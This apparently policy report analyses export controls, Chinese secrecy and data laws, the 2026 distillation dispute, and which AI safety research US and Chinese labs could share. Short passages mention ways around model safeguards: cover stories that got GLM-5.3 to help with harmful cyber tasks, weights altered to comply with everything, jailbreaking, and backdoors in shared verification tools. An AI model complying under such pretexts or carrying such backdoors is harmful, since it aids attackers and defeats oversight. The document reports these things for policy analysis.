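The department listed Zhipu and the Beijing Academy over alleged links to military modernisation, not because of their safety work. But the licence requirement has no general exception for safety, so an American laboratory can't privately send the Beijing Academy a method for making models refuse to help with weapons without a licence. It can still publish the method, write a paper with the Academy's scientists and receive whatever they send. The regulations also contain a special allowance for work on technical standards.

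The US government can also add a Chinese partner to its list of restricted firms after a project has begun. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A separate rule would extend the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) suspends that rule until 10 January 2027. A laboratory that starts a two-year project with an unlisted Chinese partner therefore cannot be sure that it will be legally able to finish.

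### Weights and access

The United States briefly had an export control specific to model weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, created classification 4E091 for the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. The Trump administration never enforced it. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally removed the classification, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule instead restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres.

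Weights still come under the general regulations unless the developer has published them. Handing them over is probably a release of technology, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. As written, the regulations would let an American company send the weights of its best model to an unlisted civilian laboratory in China without a licence, but the Commerce Department could impose a licence requirement by writing to the company, as it did with Anthropic.

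Export control regulations do not cover published weights, and Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers can no longer control weights they have published. It is less clear whether the government could stop a developer from publishing weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether the US Constitution protects weights as speech.

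The June letter to Anthropic went beyond weights by treating remote use of a hosted model as an export. The Harvard essay calls this "a considerable stretch", because users only exchange messages with the model and never see its weights or source code. The department could reply that users might distil the model from its answers. But the deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes recover source code from it. Mayer Brown notes that the department had advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export unless technology or source code was transferred.

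The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. An Anthropic customer had sued a week earlier. For now, a Chinese evaluator who tests an American model online is probably not receiving an export, but the department has claimed the power to treat such testing as one.

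The directive may also discourage people from reporting problems. It was issued after an American company warned officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. The next company to find such a flaw might hesitate to tell anyone if doing so could lead to a worldwide shutdown.

### Chinese secrecy and data laws

China's State Secrets Law, last revised in February 2024, covers information that affects national security and interests and that an authorised body has classified for a limited period. It expressly includes information about science and technology. A private laboratory could produce state secrets if, for example, it tested models for the army. The laboratory might own the results, but it could not declassify them. Giving state secrets to foreigners normally carries five to ten years in prison, and serious cases can bring a life sentence.

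It can be hard for outsiders to tell what counts as a state secret. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison over the purchase of a database on Chinese oil wells. Xue said he had thought the database was an ordinary commercial product, and that officials had classified it only after the sale. A Chinese researcher with unpublished findings about a dangerous model might reasonably worry that officials would classify them after they had been shared. The 2024 revision of China's state secrets law also requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. Staff at a state testing institute may therefore have to withhold unclassified results too.

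Article 36 of the Data Security Law, which would keep the Hangzhou firm's training logs from an American court, is narrower than foreign companies sometimes fear. It applies only to data provided to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies, though the data need not be sensitive. The fine for a violation can reach RMB 1 million, or RMB 5 million if the consequences are serious.

Most scientific exchange involves no court or police force, so article 36 does not cover it. It is less clear whether the article applies when a Chinese company wants to send test results to CAISI, the US government body that tests advanced models. CAISI has no enforcement powers, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which investigates export violations. A cautious Chinese lawyer would probably ask for approval first.

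Other parts of the law apply regardless of who receives the data. They create a category of "important data", which generally needs a government security assessment before it goes abroad, and a more strictly regulated category of "core data". China's newest export controls also use both categories.

### China's October 2026 draft

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the national catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The commerce ministry described the revision as routine and not directed at any country, as Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports. Four days later the ministry accused the United States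 of "overstretching the concept of national security" by ordering federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

Under the proposed thresholds that 荣 sets out, a model's core technology would need an export licence if the model was trained with at least 10^26 operations (the figure the American weights rule used), had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten most capable. The proposal would ban exports of models trained on core data and of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code. It would require a licence for AI-assisted methods of finding software vulnerabilities, which China's vulnerability rules already affect.

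Under the draft, a company exports technology if it transfers ownership to a foreign party, licenses the intellectual property for use abroad, or installs an unpublished restricted model overseas. An owner who waives its rights by granting a foreign licence may therefore need permission to do so. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

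The draft exempts technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks in the top ten, but its developer has published the weights under a permissive licence, so the new controls would not restrict it. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which has more than two trillion parameters, is closed, so the exemption would not cover it.

American export law generally lets a company avoid controls by publishing. The Chinese exemption covers what a company has "already" published, but does not clearly permit it to publish the next restricted model. AsiaOne reports that open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which suggests that some releases would still need a licence. In July the commerce ministry reportedly discussed export controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Trivium China, a consultancy, thought the talks could change how Chinese companies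 release model weights.

Under the proposal, companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance, and this duty lasts until a final list takes effect, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics, cited in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), said the duty applies even to exports already under way, but stressed that an export control is usually not a ban. Still, the ministry learns of a registered transfer before it happens, and a company that depends on the ministry's goodwill may not want to be the first to register a gift to an American laboratory.

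### If the owner waived everything

Suppose an owner gives up every patent, copyright, trade secret and contract claim in an item, then sends it privately to a civilian laboratory in the other country. The sender has no reason to expect a military use, and neither government has classified the item. The table gives the likely legal position in early December 2026.

| Item | US to an unlisted Chinese laboratory | US to a laboratory on the Entity List | China to an American laboratory |
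|---|---|---|---|
| Published paper | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Unpublished safety method | Usually lawful without a licence | Needs a licence, unless shared as research intended for publication | Usually lawful; registration if it is part of a listed technology |
| Dangerous-capability test questions | Depends on the content | Needs a licence if unpublished | Depends on the content |
| Published model weights | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
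| Unpublished model weights | Lawful on paper, but the Commerce Department could step in | Needs a licence | Registration if above a threshold; a licence or a ban if the draft becomes final |

A waiver achieves the most for safety methods. Export law probably does not prevent an American company from sending a safety method to an unlisted Chinese laboratory. It is less certain that a Chinese laboratory could send one to an American company, because a method for training a top-ten model safely could count as part of that model's core technology.

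Test questions are harder to classify. If a test measures whether a model can help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen, the questions alone may reveal little, but the answer key could contain production details that need an export licence to be shared with China unless they come from published sources. US law is stricter about nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about weapon design is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works for a private company and has never seen a government file.

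The same problem arises when a Chinese laboratory wants to share a cyber test. The test might consist of ordinary written questions, which the draft would not clearly cover. If it came with an AI tool that wrote and altered malware, the draft would bar the laboratory from exporting the tool. Publishing the tests would not solve the problem for either country's laboratories, because it would help attackers and let developers train on the answers.

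### A real obstacle or an excuse

Export controls are a real obstacle to working with a listed partner. A wilful violation of the American regulations can bring up to twenty years in prison, and a company can owe civil penalties even for an accidental one. Lawyers therefore advise clients to stay well within the rules. In May 2019, days after the United States listed Huawei, the engineering society IEEE barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the decision within a week, after the Commerce Department clarified that peer review could continue. The regulations had never required the ban, but while it lasted it excluded Huawei's employees as effectively as a legally required ban would have.

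Export controls also give companies a respectable reason to withhold what they would have kept secret anyway. Direct evidence of this is scarce because companies rarely explain why they did not share something. However, OpenAI would not normally need an export licence to give Google the full details of a safety method, yet American laboratories keep much of this material from each other too. Commercial secrecy explains that better than export controls do, so lifting the controls would do little to get that material shared.

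The excuse is weakest for ordinary safety methods, which an American company could usually publish or send to an unlisted laboratory. It is much stronger for test questions with dangerous answers, and for anything unpublished that a listed organisation wants. In China, the October draft has made the excuse more plausible for the largest developers, because their methods may be hard to separate from the models that the ministries want to control.

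Commercial secrecy and state control also reinforce each other. Baidu kept ERNIE 5.0 closed before the ministries published their draft, so the new controls cannot have been the reason. But because the model is closed, Baidu may now need the state's permission to share it.

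## Distillation and the charge of theft

The owner of a closed model can keep its weights secret, but customers receive the model's answers. In distillation, a developer uses those answers to train another model. American officials and companies call Chinese developers' use of this technique theft. The law only partly supports that charge, depending on how the developers got access and what they took.

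### How distillation works

Lee's *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* traces distillation to Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, who described it at Google in 2015. They trained a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". For a photo of a husky, an ordinary training label would be just "dog". The teacher might give a probability of 0.90 to dog, 0.09 to wolf and 0.01 to cat, which also shows that huskies look more like wolves than like cats. Training adjusts the student to minimise −Σ p log q, where p is the teacher's probability for each answer and q is the student's. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match.

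Companies that sell access to language models generally return text without the full set of probabilities. A developer distilling another company's model therefore works from the text:

1. It writes prompts, for example 50,000 programming problems.
2. It collects the teacher's solutions and throws away those that fail a test.
3. It adjusts the student's parameters so that the student becomes more likely to produce the remaining solutions, one word fragment at a time.
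4. It may also have the teacher grade the student's own attempts, and train the student towards the kind that score well.

The developer never sees the teacher's weights or code.

Most distillation is uncontroversial. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in January 2025 to pass its R1 model's abilities on to smaller models. American laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. They also distil each other's models. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had done some distillation of OpenAI's models, according to Sokhansanj's *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026).

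### The accusations

Three American developers complained about distillation in February 2026. Just Security reported that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest outputs. According to Lawfare, Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and its terms of service forbade this use. Anthropic also said MiniMax had switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

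The White House took up the complaint on 23 April in a memorandum, NSTM-4. Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models, as quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. He promised to share information with American companies and explore how to hold the perpetrators accountable, but announced no penalties. The State Department reportedly told its diplomats the next day to raise the matter with other governments, and sent Beijing a formal message.

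Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July. Six days later Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026).

The most detailed accusation came on 8 September, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory naming six firms. The table compares the advisory, as reported in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, with Anthropic's figures.

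| Firm | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic in February | What the agencies alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, for Kimi K2 and K3 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Extracted reasoning and reinforcement learning data |
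| Alibaba | Not named | Distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 for its Qwen models |
| StepFun | Not named | Took reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | Not named | Took billions of tokens (word fragments) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The agencies wrote that distillation formed "the core" of these companies' development strategy. They were more cautious about the Chinese state, judging only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

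### The replies

China's commerce ministry answered the Kimi accusation on 27 July. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), a spokesperson said that the American claims lacked evidence and legal backing. The spokesperson argued that distillation can't explain Chinese models because they come out too soon after American ones and are sometimes too good. The spokesperson also accused the United States of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

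The argument from timing is weaker than it sounds, because a developer can spend months training a model on ordinary text and add distilled examples near the end. If Anthropic is right about MiniMax, a distiller can also switch teacher models within a day. The charge of a double standard is doubtful too, at least where the Chinese developer gave permission. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly lets others distil it, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid distilling its models.

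After the September advisory, Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Next Web reported that none of the six firms responded to requests for comment.

### What the evidence shows

Large-scale distillation probably took place. Three American companies reported it separately, and Anthropic said it had matched account data to particular DeepSeek researchers and to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But the companies have an interest in the outcome, and outsiders cannot check the underlying records.

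It is much less clear how far the Chinese models depend on distillation. Just Security, which favours sanctions, conceded in the spring that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory. Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax had, yet makes some of China's most powerful models. But the number of exchanges is only a rough guide to dependence. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are equal in number to almost a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used to distil R1, so even the smallest of the three campaigns could have supplied a useful training set.

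Researchers doubted the claim about Kimi K3 in particular. Fable 5 had been public only since 1 July, which they thought left too little time to distil it and train so large a model, according to TechCrunch's reporting as summarised in Shopifreaks' *White House tech policy chief accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Their objection is strong if the claim is that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers, but weaker if Moonshot only used some of them to refine the model late in training. Kratsios's statement that Moonshot distilled Fable "for the development of" K3 could mean either. Customers had also been using Fable before Anthropic switched it off in June, which also weakens the objection.

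Newer evidence suggests that at least one firm does rely on distillation. In late November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cited an unnamed person who said that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. Z.AI did not immediately comment. Losing access to American models' answers has slowed the company, but it is still releasing models. That week it released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it said could match much larger ones.

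### Copyright

To win a copyright case, Anthropic would have to show that it owned the copyright in a work and that the distiller copied protected expression from it. Distillation does not copy the model's code, so the claim would have to rest on the model's answers. American law requires a human author for copyright, and an answer that Claude writes by itself does not have one. Sokhansanj rules out the copyright theory for these reasons, and adds that ownership of outputs would give AI companies control over text they did not write.

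Chinese law protects AI-generated works more readily, but that would not help Anthropic much. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI-generated picture and awarded it to the person who had chosen the prompts and settings. By that reasoning, the distiller would have the better claim to Claude's answers. The big developers' terms of service also generally give customers whatever rights exist in the output, although a developer could reply that someone who signed up under a false name has no right to rely on those terms.

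American laboratories have another reason not to press this theory. Authors and publishers are suing them for training on copyrighted works, and the laboratories have defended such training as fair use. If a laboratory won damages because a rival trained on its outputs, the ruling would give those plaintiffs a precedent.

### Trade secrets

Improper means would be the easiest part of a trade secret claim to prove, because opening an account under a false name is misrepresentation. A company that lied about its identity and location would also struggle to argue that it had lawfully reverse-engineered the model.

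The secret is harder to identify. The weights and the training recipe are secrets, but the distiller gets only the model's answers, which anyone with an account can get. Sokhansanj therefore thinks a trade secret claim is very unlikely to succeed under current law. One recent plaintiff brought such a claim over jailbreaking (prompting a model so that it ignores its restrictions), but the case settled before the court ruled on the claim.

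Officials and company representatives have pressed the claim more firmly than legal scholars have. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, called adversarial distillation industrial espionage, Shopifreaks reported. The best precedent for that view is *Compulife Software v. Newman*. Compulife let the public look up life insurance quotes on the web, and a competitor's agent used a bot to collect more than 43 million of them. The federal appeals court in Atlanta held in 2020 that taking so many could be misappropriation even though each quote was public, and in 2024 it upheld a judgment for Compulife. A laboratory could similarly argue that taking 13 million answers from Claude is misappropriation even if each answer is public in the same sense.

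Sokhansanj replies that *Compulife* concerned a proprietary database and allegations of copied code. The database matters because Compulife's quotes came from a compilation that the company already had and that the bot partly rebuilt, whereas Claude composes its answers on request. Anthropic would have to claim that the model's general way of answering is secret while selling it to millions of customers.

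The trade secret claim is stronger for hidden reasoning, the step-by-step working that a model produces before its answer and developers often withhold. Sokhansanj, writing in July, saw no evidence that distillers were obtaining full non-public reasoning. The September advisory accused MiniMax of extracting reasoning data, but a model asked to explain its reasoning may produce a plausible reconstruction instead of the hidden text. A court would need to compare the extracted data with the hidden text. Prosecutors might not need that comparison, because American law also punishes attempted theft of trade secrets.

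*Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (Mandel, Choksi and colleagues, 2026) explains that courts and legislatures have broadly permitted reverse engineering partly because it was slow and expensive, which gave the original maker a head start. AI agents have made it cheap for many digital products. The paper considers tightening the law, leaving it alone, and freeing reverse engineering further, but endorses none of these. The lower cost gives defenders of the trade secret claim a reason to change the law, but it does not show that distillation already breaks it.

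In China, the company might have a stronger claim outside trade secret law. A court applying the 2026 trade secret rules would have to decide whether someone who opened an account under a false name had obtained the product through a public channel. The revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law forbids a business to use fraud or get around technical protections to obtain data that another business lawfully holds, even if the data is not secret, when this harms the holder and disrupts competition. It is uncertain whether a company "holds" answers that its model has not yet written.

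### Terms of service

The contract claim is the simplest. Anthropic would have to prove that the distiller agreed to its terms, broke them and caused it a loss. The terms forbid customers from training competing models on Claude's outputs, and anyone who opens an account accepts them and is bound by them, even under a false name.

Anthropic would still have to prove who the person who opened the account was working for. If that person was a reseller, the reseller is the contracting party, and the laboratory that bought the answers may not have agreed to any terms. Damages are also a problem, because the distiller paid for its queries and lost sales are hard to estimate. Nor can a contract stop a third company from downloading Kimi K3 and building on it.

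Copyright law could defeat Anthropic's contract claim. In 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed X Corp's contract claims against Bright Data, a company that copied public posts from X. He reasoned that X was using its terms to create a private version of copyright in posts it did not own. A distiller would make the same argument about Claude's answers. Even if Anthropic won, it would face the same obstacles to collecting from a defendant in China as a victim of trade secret theft.

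### Computer fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, punishes people who obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access they have. A company can sue if the intrusion cost it at least $5,000 within a year, and the cost of investigating can count towards that amount.

Breaking the terms of service is generally not enough to count as hacking under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a number plate for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database even though he misused it. By analogy, a customer who is allowed to query Claude is not hacking when they train a model on the replies.

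A company has a stronger case once it has banned the customer. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court found a violation where a firm kept using Facebook after a written demand to stop. A laboratory that opened new accounts after Anthropic had banned its old ones would be in a similar position. Sokhansanj considers this the most promising legal route and cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which defendants used other people's credentials to get past the login on a state website. The comparison is imperfect if the distillers invented their identities, because they would not have broken into anyone's existing account. Anthropic would do best to show that it had banned a particular laboratory and that the laboratory knew about the ban.

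A computer fraud claim concerns how the distiller gained access to the American company's model. It would give the company no rights over the student model, and it would not apply to a developer that openly used an authorised account.

### Penalties proposed and imposed

Under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, signed in January 2023, the US government can punish a Chinese laboratory without winning a lawsuit. The State Department used the law against Linwei Ding's company. Officials, rather than a jury, decide whether a significant theft has occurred, but the theft must still involve a trade secret.

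The State Department has announced sanctions under the Act twice, and neither case involved distillation. The first sanctions, on 24 February 2026, targeted a Russian national and two companies accused of brokering trade secrets stolen from an American firm, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The second, in October, targeted Ding's company and its backers. The October penalties were fairly narrow. VOA Chinese reported that they bar Americans from investing in the five entities or buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds.

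The Commerce Department can add an organisation to the Entity List if it concludes that the organisation acts against American national security or foreign policy interests, without finding that it stole anything. Zhipu was already on the list for other reasons. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the department had added no Chinese company over distillation. It appears to have added none by early December either.

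Congress has considered a broader measure, H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the firms responsible for extraction attacks, require a public list of them, and have officials vote on adding them to the Entity List. It would also let the president block their property and prohibit dealings in it. The bill does not appear to have become law.

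These measures could obstruct safety work. If the Commerce Department listed DeepSeek, an American laboratory would need a licence to send it an unpublished safety method. Blocking sanctions would go further, because they normally also prohibit services, such as testing a company's model on its behalf. The exceptions to H.R. 8283 that Just Security describes cover humanitarian aid, intelligence, law enforcement, national security and international obligations, but not safety research.

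Analysts disagree about whether penalties would work. Just Security argues that Chinese laboratories gain a lot from distillation at little risk, and that only the government can make the consequences serious enough to deter them. Sokhansanj would rather help American companies detect false accounts and exchange warnings about them, and assure the companies that these exchanges would not break antitrust law. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* calls for policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. The clearest effect reported so far is the delay at Z.AI, which is attributed to the companies' own defences.

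### Do distilled models lose their safeguards?

Anthropic argues that distillation is also a safety problem, because models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible because a developer distilling Claude for coding ability will ask it for code, which leaves few refusals of dangerous requests in the student model's training data.

Tests of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 revealed weak safeguards but not their cause. The model refused openly harmful cyber tasks but complied 64% of the time when the tester offered a plausible cover story, according to Anthropic's results as reported by Mandel and colleagues. Someone had also altered a copy of the downloadable weights so that it complied with every request. Distillation may have contributed to the model's compliance with cover stories, but so may Z.AI's own safety training. Altered weights are a risk with any open-weight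 model. Sokhansanj suggests that CAISI study whether distillation transfers safeguards or strips them.

Defences against distillation can hinder safety research too. The September advisory recommended that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. The Next Web objected that customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and never know. A Chinese safety tester sending thousands of similar prompts could easily be suspected, and would then publish wrong results.

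### The effect on the talks

In July, as American officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3, analysts warned that sanctions could cause the AI talks to fail. The Chinese commerce ministry promised "all measures necessary" in response to any harm, but in the same statement asked for more dialogue on AI.

The talks went ahead. The September meeting in New York took place twelve days after the advisory, and the two governments agreed on the AI Dialogue later that week. Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen in November, a month after the sanctions on Ding's company and on the day the new American rule on remote use of chips took effect.

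Beijing was therefore willing to keep talking despite public accusations, a few narrow sanctions and a serious new restriction on computing power. But the analysts may still be right, because the United States never imposed the sanctions they had warned about and did not sanction DeepSeek or Moonshot. If it held back to avoid friction with Beijing, the reason Stan gave for not listing DeepSeek in June, then the talks continued partly because officials shared the analysts' fear.

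The sequence of events also isn't enough to establish how much the dispute harmed cooperation. Anger over distillation may have kept safety methods out of the September agreement, but military rivalry and export controls could have kept them out on their own. Sanctions on DeepSeek or Moonshot while the AI Dialogue was meeting would test the July warning more directly.

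## Safety research: publishing, licensing or withholding it

An American company can usually send an ordinary safety method to an unlisted Chinese laboratory without an export licence, as the waiver test showed. Companies still keep many of their methods to themselves. One explanation blames intellectual property, in five steps:

1. Safety methods are entangled with valuable know-how.
2. Disclosing a method destroys or endangers the owner's legal protection.
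3. The owner has weak remedies if somebody misuses the method in the other country.
4. Firms therefore withhold their methods.
5. The methods they withhold would have made the other country's systems safer.

The argument holds only if every step is correct. Its conclusion is that intellectual property law discourages sharing, but its points about lost protection and weak remedies imply that the law protects owners too little. If that is right, stronger rights would lead to more sharing.

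### Know-how inside safety methods

The clearest case of entanglement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers that would get higher ratings. RLHF can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model more useful generally. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that the same technique could make a model adhere to Communist Party ideology. The commentary also gives two less direct examples. A developer could use a test of a model's hacking ability to train that ability into the model. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. These designs are no safer, but they would help Chinese developers who are short of advanced chips.

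Other safety work reveals much less. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for subjects that American and Chinese experts could discuss at unofficial meetings without helping each other build more dangerous systems. Guest and Williams were wary of RLHF and some interpretability research, but more comfortable with methods for keeping AI systems safe when they interact, stopping them from seeking excessive influence, and detecting hazardous behaviour.

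How much sensitive information a method reveals also depends on how much detail is shared. A company could explain how its monitoring system raises an alarm without revealing how it trained the model being monitored. In the early 1960s, the United States similarly gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons.

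### Four areas of research, rated for risk

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, rated whole areas of research instead of single methods. They considered four ways in which cooperation could harm a country:

- It could advance the most capable AI systems everywhere, including their dangerous abilities.
- It could improve a rival's AI relative to the country's own.
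- It could expose sensitive information about other strategic matters, such as the country's digital infrastructure.
- It could give a malicious partner an opportunity, for example to plant a backdoor in shared software.

They then considered these risks in four areas. Verification mechanisms let one party check another's claims about, for example, how much computing power it used or which data it trained a model on. Protocols are written procedures and standards, including company safety frameworks, a common definition of an AI incident, and rules for securing model weights. Infrastructure is the hardware and software for safety research, such as testing platforms, monitoring systems and a shared computing cluster. Evaluations are methods for testing models.

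| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival in particular | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

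Bucknall and colleagues favour verification because it mostly confirms claims about a system rather than improving it. The parties can also agree in advance what a check may reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let each other fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. But designing a checking device could require detailed knowledge of a rival's chips, and a partner might build in a backdoor that let it fake compliance. The paper suggests developing verification tools in the open and paying people to find flaws in them.

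Protocols get the lowest ratings because they record what all the parties already know. The main danger is political, since states and companies have used standard-setting to advance their own interests.

A shared computing cluster is riskier because a partner could use it to build a harmful system. Evaluations are riskier because the techniques testers use to draw out a model's best performance can also make it more capable in ordinary use. Tests for weapons-related abilities also require specialist knowledge that governments guard. The paper does not advise rivals to avoid these areas altogether, and it finds little danger in sharing general testing software or studying why test results are unreliable.

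These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and the paper did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation. The ratings also provide little evidence about trade secrets. A protocol is safe to share largely because it contains no secrets, so agreement on one would not show that companies were willing to share valuable know-how. Verification is a better test of that willingness, because a company might own a new checking method that its rivals would pay for.

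The paper's co-authorship data show that American and Chinese researchers already collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, and it has stayed ahead since. Americans with no foreign co-author still produce most of the safety research. The figures exclude 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so they do not show how academics responded to the most recent restrictions.

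Academic contacts appear to have survived. The prize essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) argues that joint research on AI governance intensified after January 2025 while official cooperation collapsed. Its examples include twelve rounds of talks between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, which produced a glossary of AI terms that the two sides updated in January 2026. Glossaries and consensus statements contain few commercial secrets, so this continued work is weak evidence about what companies would share.

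### RAND's warning and Carnegie's reply

The RAND commentary accepts that the United States has an interest in safer Chinese AI, but advises against pursuing it through technical cooperation. It warns that giving China "seatbelts and brakes" would let Chinese organisations drive faster. A more controllable model is more likely to be used in a weapon or a power station, where it could still fail. American officials once refused to share permissive action links with Pakistan because they similarly feared that it would feel secure enough to keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness.

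RAND suggests discussing risk management, red lines, incident reporting and how to run a safety institute instead. The United States might learn more from China than it teaches on some of these topics, since all three Chinese AI regulations in force at the time required some form of incident reporting.

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) takes a more permissive view of sharing safety research. Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce risks for its own reasons, without a binding agreement, and the two would exchange some knowledge that helped both do so. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that if a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to have it.

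Analysts disagree most about sharing dangerous-capability tests. Sheehan thinks exchanging approaches to these tests could be among the most valuable results of the talks. RAND cites a hacking test as an example of what could backfire, and Bucknall and colleagues rate evaluations among the riskier areas for cooperation. Sheehan also recognizes the danger and would discuss testing more broadly if the details proved too sensitive.

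Sheehan's rule usefully counts benefits as well as risks, but it is hard to apply. There is no agreed measure of "25 percent safer", and a 2 percent gain in capability could matter a great deal if it let a model complete an attack it had previously failed. RAND's caution also has a weakness. As the commentary acknowledges, skilled Chinese researchers will probably discover most of the same techniques themselves. It answers that a lead of a few months could still be important, especially if AI progress speeds up. That answer is stronger for a method that improves capabilities than for one that mainly prevents accidents, because the less safe Chinese systems would also expose Americans to accidents during those months.

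### Arrow's paradox

Companies willing to sell a safety method face a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow identified in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A buyer cannot tell what information is worth until he has it, but by then he "has in effect acquired it without cost". For example, an American company might offer a Chinese company a training step that halves the number of successful jailbreaks. The Chinese company would want to see the step before paying, but would no longer need to pay once it had seen it.

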